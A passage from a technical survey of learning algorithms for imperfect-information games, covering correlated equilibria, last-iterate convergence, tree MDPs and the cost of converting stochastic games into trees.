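Fiegel and colleagues tested LocalOMD on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice, with 12, 1,092 and 24,570 actions in each player's tree. They averaged five simulations of up to about ten million trajectories and tuned each algorithm's learning rates separately. LocalOMD came closer to equilibrium than balanced CFR in all three games. It did better than BalancedFTRL, a 2023 algorithm with a near-optimal rate, on Leduc poker but worse on liar's dice. LocalOMD's loss estimates varied less, as intended, but this did not always lead to faster learning.

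### Learning correlated equilibria

In games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, the same algorithms lead to a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), in which the players follow a policy profile drawn at random from those recorded. Balanced OMD needs about $H^3\max_i X_iA_i/\epsilon^2$ trajectories to reach this equilibrium, where player $i$ has $X_i$ information sets and $A_i$ actions.

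An extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) also has to rule out gains from disobeying individual recommendations. Song, Mei and Bai (2022) give the first algorithm that learns an EFCE from trajectories, in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*. They define a family of equilibria, $K$-EFCE, in which a deviating player keeps receiving recommendations until they have disobeyed $K$ times. With $K=1$, this is the usual EFCE for trees. With $K=H$, the recommendations never stop, as in Brown's definition, but the deviator may also base their actions on earlier recommendations. An $H$-EFCE therefore satisfies Brown's condition once $\epsilon$ is rescaled.

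A larger $K$ makes learning harder because a deviator can arrive at an information set with more different histories of recommendations. At step 10 of a game with three actions, a player who has never disobeyed has only one possible history, since each recommendation matches the action taken. If the player may have disobeyed once, there are 18 more, because the mismatch can be at any of nine steps and involve either of two other actions. The learner at each information set has to keep its regret low for all these histories. The algorithm takes on the order of

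$$\frac{\max_i X_iA_i^{K+1}}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories for $K\le H$, apart from logarithms and powers of $H$. With 1,000 information sets, three actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 900,000 for an ordinary EFCE and 8.1 million for $K=3$.

### Convergence without averaging

The results for Nash equilibrium so far concern average policies, while the players' current policies may keep cycling. Averages are easy to store in a table but not in a neural network. One has to keep many copies of the network or train a second one to imitate the average, as Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) point out in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*.

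Liu and colleagues' own algorithm, QFR, uses no importance weights. It multiplies each value by the probability of reaching the information set, including the player's own contribution to that probability, so a plain average over trajectories estimates the product. The learning rate increases with depth, so play changes more slowly at early steps than at later ones. Brown's players also let later steps settle first, but by fixing the estimates completely. Liu and colleagues prove best-iterate convergence, which means at least one of the policies produced during learning comes close to the equilibrium of a slightly modified game.

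Last-iterate convergence is stronger, because the current policies themselves must approach equilibrium. The 2023 preprint of the fixed-sampling paper, *Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games*, listed this as an open question when players see only trajectories. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) answered it for two-player zero-sum games in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. With high probability, the error of the current policies after $t$ trajectories is of order $t^{-1/4}$ for every $t$, up to a logarithmic factor.

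They first prove the result for one-step games and then extend it to trees through the sequence form. The algorithm is mirror descent with the log-barrier

$$\Psi(\mu)=-\sum_{x,a}\log\mu(x,a),$$

which grows without limit as any entry of the plan approaches zero. A small multiple of the barrier also enters the losses and fades as $t^{-1/4}$, pulling the plan away from zero and damping the cycles. The barrier measures each change relative to the size of the entry. An estimated loss of 100 at an entry of 0.01 therefore counts only as $100\times0.01=1$, so large importance weights no longer destabilise the updates.

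In 2025, the same group proved that players who cannot tell each other their actions cannot be guaranteed a better last-iterate rate than $t^{-1/4}$, even in one-step games. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ with the current policies therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ trajectories, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for the average policies. For $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 trajectories instead of 100, before any factors for the size of the game. Each update also changes the whole tree, whereas IXOMD changes only the path just played. Fiegel and colleagues do not calculate the constants but expect them to be large in theory.

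### When the opponent stays the same

Finding the best response to a fixed opponent is an easier problem. The game is then a Markov decision process in which exactly one path leads to each state. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) treats every deterministic policy as a separate action and applies two standard bandit algorithms, LUCB to find a good policy and UCB to keep regret low. The number of policies is exponential in the number of states, but the policies can share data.

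The player is assumed to know the rewards but not the probability $q(\sigma)$, for each end of the game $\sigma$, that chance and the opponent make the moves leading there. This probability is the counterpart of $c(x)$ in the sequence form. Every trajectory in which the player's policy allows $\sigma$ provides data on $q(\sigma)$, whether or not play gets there. The estimate is the share of these trajectories that end at $\sigma$, without importance weights. In the card game, any policy that bets on a low card and raises after a call provides data on the 0.3.

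A policy's value is the sum of $q(\sigma)$ times the total reward at $\sigma$, over all the ends it allows. If there are at least $n$ trajectories for each of these ends, the estimated value is too low by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{3n}\ln\frac1\delta}$$

with probability at most $\delta$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 0.09, with total rewards between 0 and 1. The estimates are not independent, since a trajectory that reaches one end cannot reach another. But this makes the errors partly cancel, so the usual bounds still hold.

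The resulting bounds on regret and sample size have one term for each terminal node of the game tree rather than one for each policy. Shah and colleagues report that their methods consistently beat the alternatives on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves and millions of states. The guarantees do not cover an opponent who is also learning, because $q(\sigma)$ would then change over time.

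### What a stochastic game costs as a tree

Kozuno and colleagues consider a direct comparison with algorithms for stochastic games impossible, because their own requires a tree. Converting the stochastic game into a tree makes one possible. If any state can follow any other, a player who remembers all states and their own actions has $S(SN)^{h-1}$ information sets at step $h$. The total is

$$X=S\,\frac{(SN)^H-1}{SN-1},$$

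so $XN$ is slightly more than $(SN)^H$. Every action opens equally many information sets in this tree, so the balanced policy is just uniform play.

For five states, two actions per player and a permitted gain of 0.1 per step, the rates give the following numbers, without constants and logarithms:

| Horizon | Information sets per player | Balanced OMD on the tree | V-learning | Parallel Local Learning |
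|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,555 | 4.4 million | 64,000 | $10^{22}$ |
| 8 | 56 million | 89 billion | 512,000 | $10^{29}$ |
| 16 | $5.6\times10^{15}$ | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | 4.1 million | $10^{39}$ |

Brown rejected the conversion because it scales exponentially, and the tree is a poor choice compared with V-learning. But in this example the tree's rate is far lower than the worst-case bound for Parallel Local Learning, and exceeds it only at about 160 steps. The bound's $(S+1)^H$ grows more slowly than the tree's $(SN)^H$, but its other factors are very large. The comparison somewhat favours the tree, since Balanced OMD finds only a CCE. On the tree, the rate for an ordinary EFCE has an extra factor of $N$, and the rate for an $H$-EFCE has an extra factor of $N^H$.

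Whether the tree can also beat V-learning depends on how often different paths meet. Balanced OMD needs $H^3XN/\epsilon^2$ trajectories for a CCE and V-learning needs $H^5SN/\epsilon^2$, so the tree has the better rate if

$$X<H^2S.$$

A stochastic game has up to $SH$ pairs of state and step, and the tree has a separate information set for each way a player can reach a pair. If all $SH$ pairs are reachable, the tree needs fewer trajectories when there are on average fewer than $H$ ways to reach a pair. If there is only one way, $X=SH$ and the tree needs $H$ times fewer trajectories. If each pair can follow from two combinations of previous state and the player's own action, the number of ways doubles at every step. The average is then 3.75 for four steps, which is below $H$, but 6.2 for five steps, which is above it. If any state can follow any other, the tree already needs more trajectories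 at two steps in the example, where it has 55 information sets and the limit is 20.

The lower bound of order $XA/\epsilon^2$ is consistent with V-learning's much smaller sample counts because it comes from trees whose branches have nothing in common. A stochastic game converted to a tree repeats the same continuation many times, and V-learning learns it only once. Players who cannot see the state cannot do this directly, because two paths to the same state may leave them with different beliefs about it.

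Balanced OMD needs more trajectories than V-learning but gives a stronger guarantee. V-learning works only if all players run it, while Balanced OMD keeps a player's regret on the converted tree at order $\sqrt{H^3(SN)^HT}$ against any opponents. This matches, up to powers of $H$, the lower bound of order $\sqrt{(SN)^HT}$ for adversarial transitions, so a player who wants protection against arbitrary opponents cannot avoid the exponential dependence on $H$.
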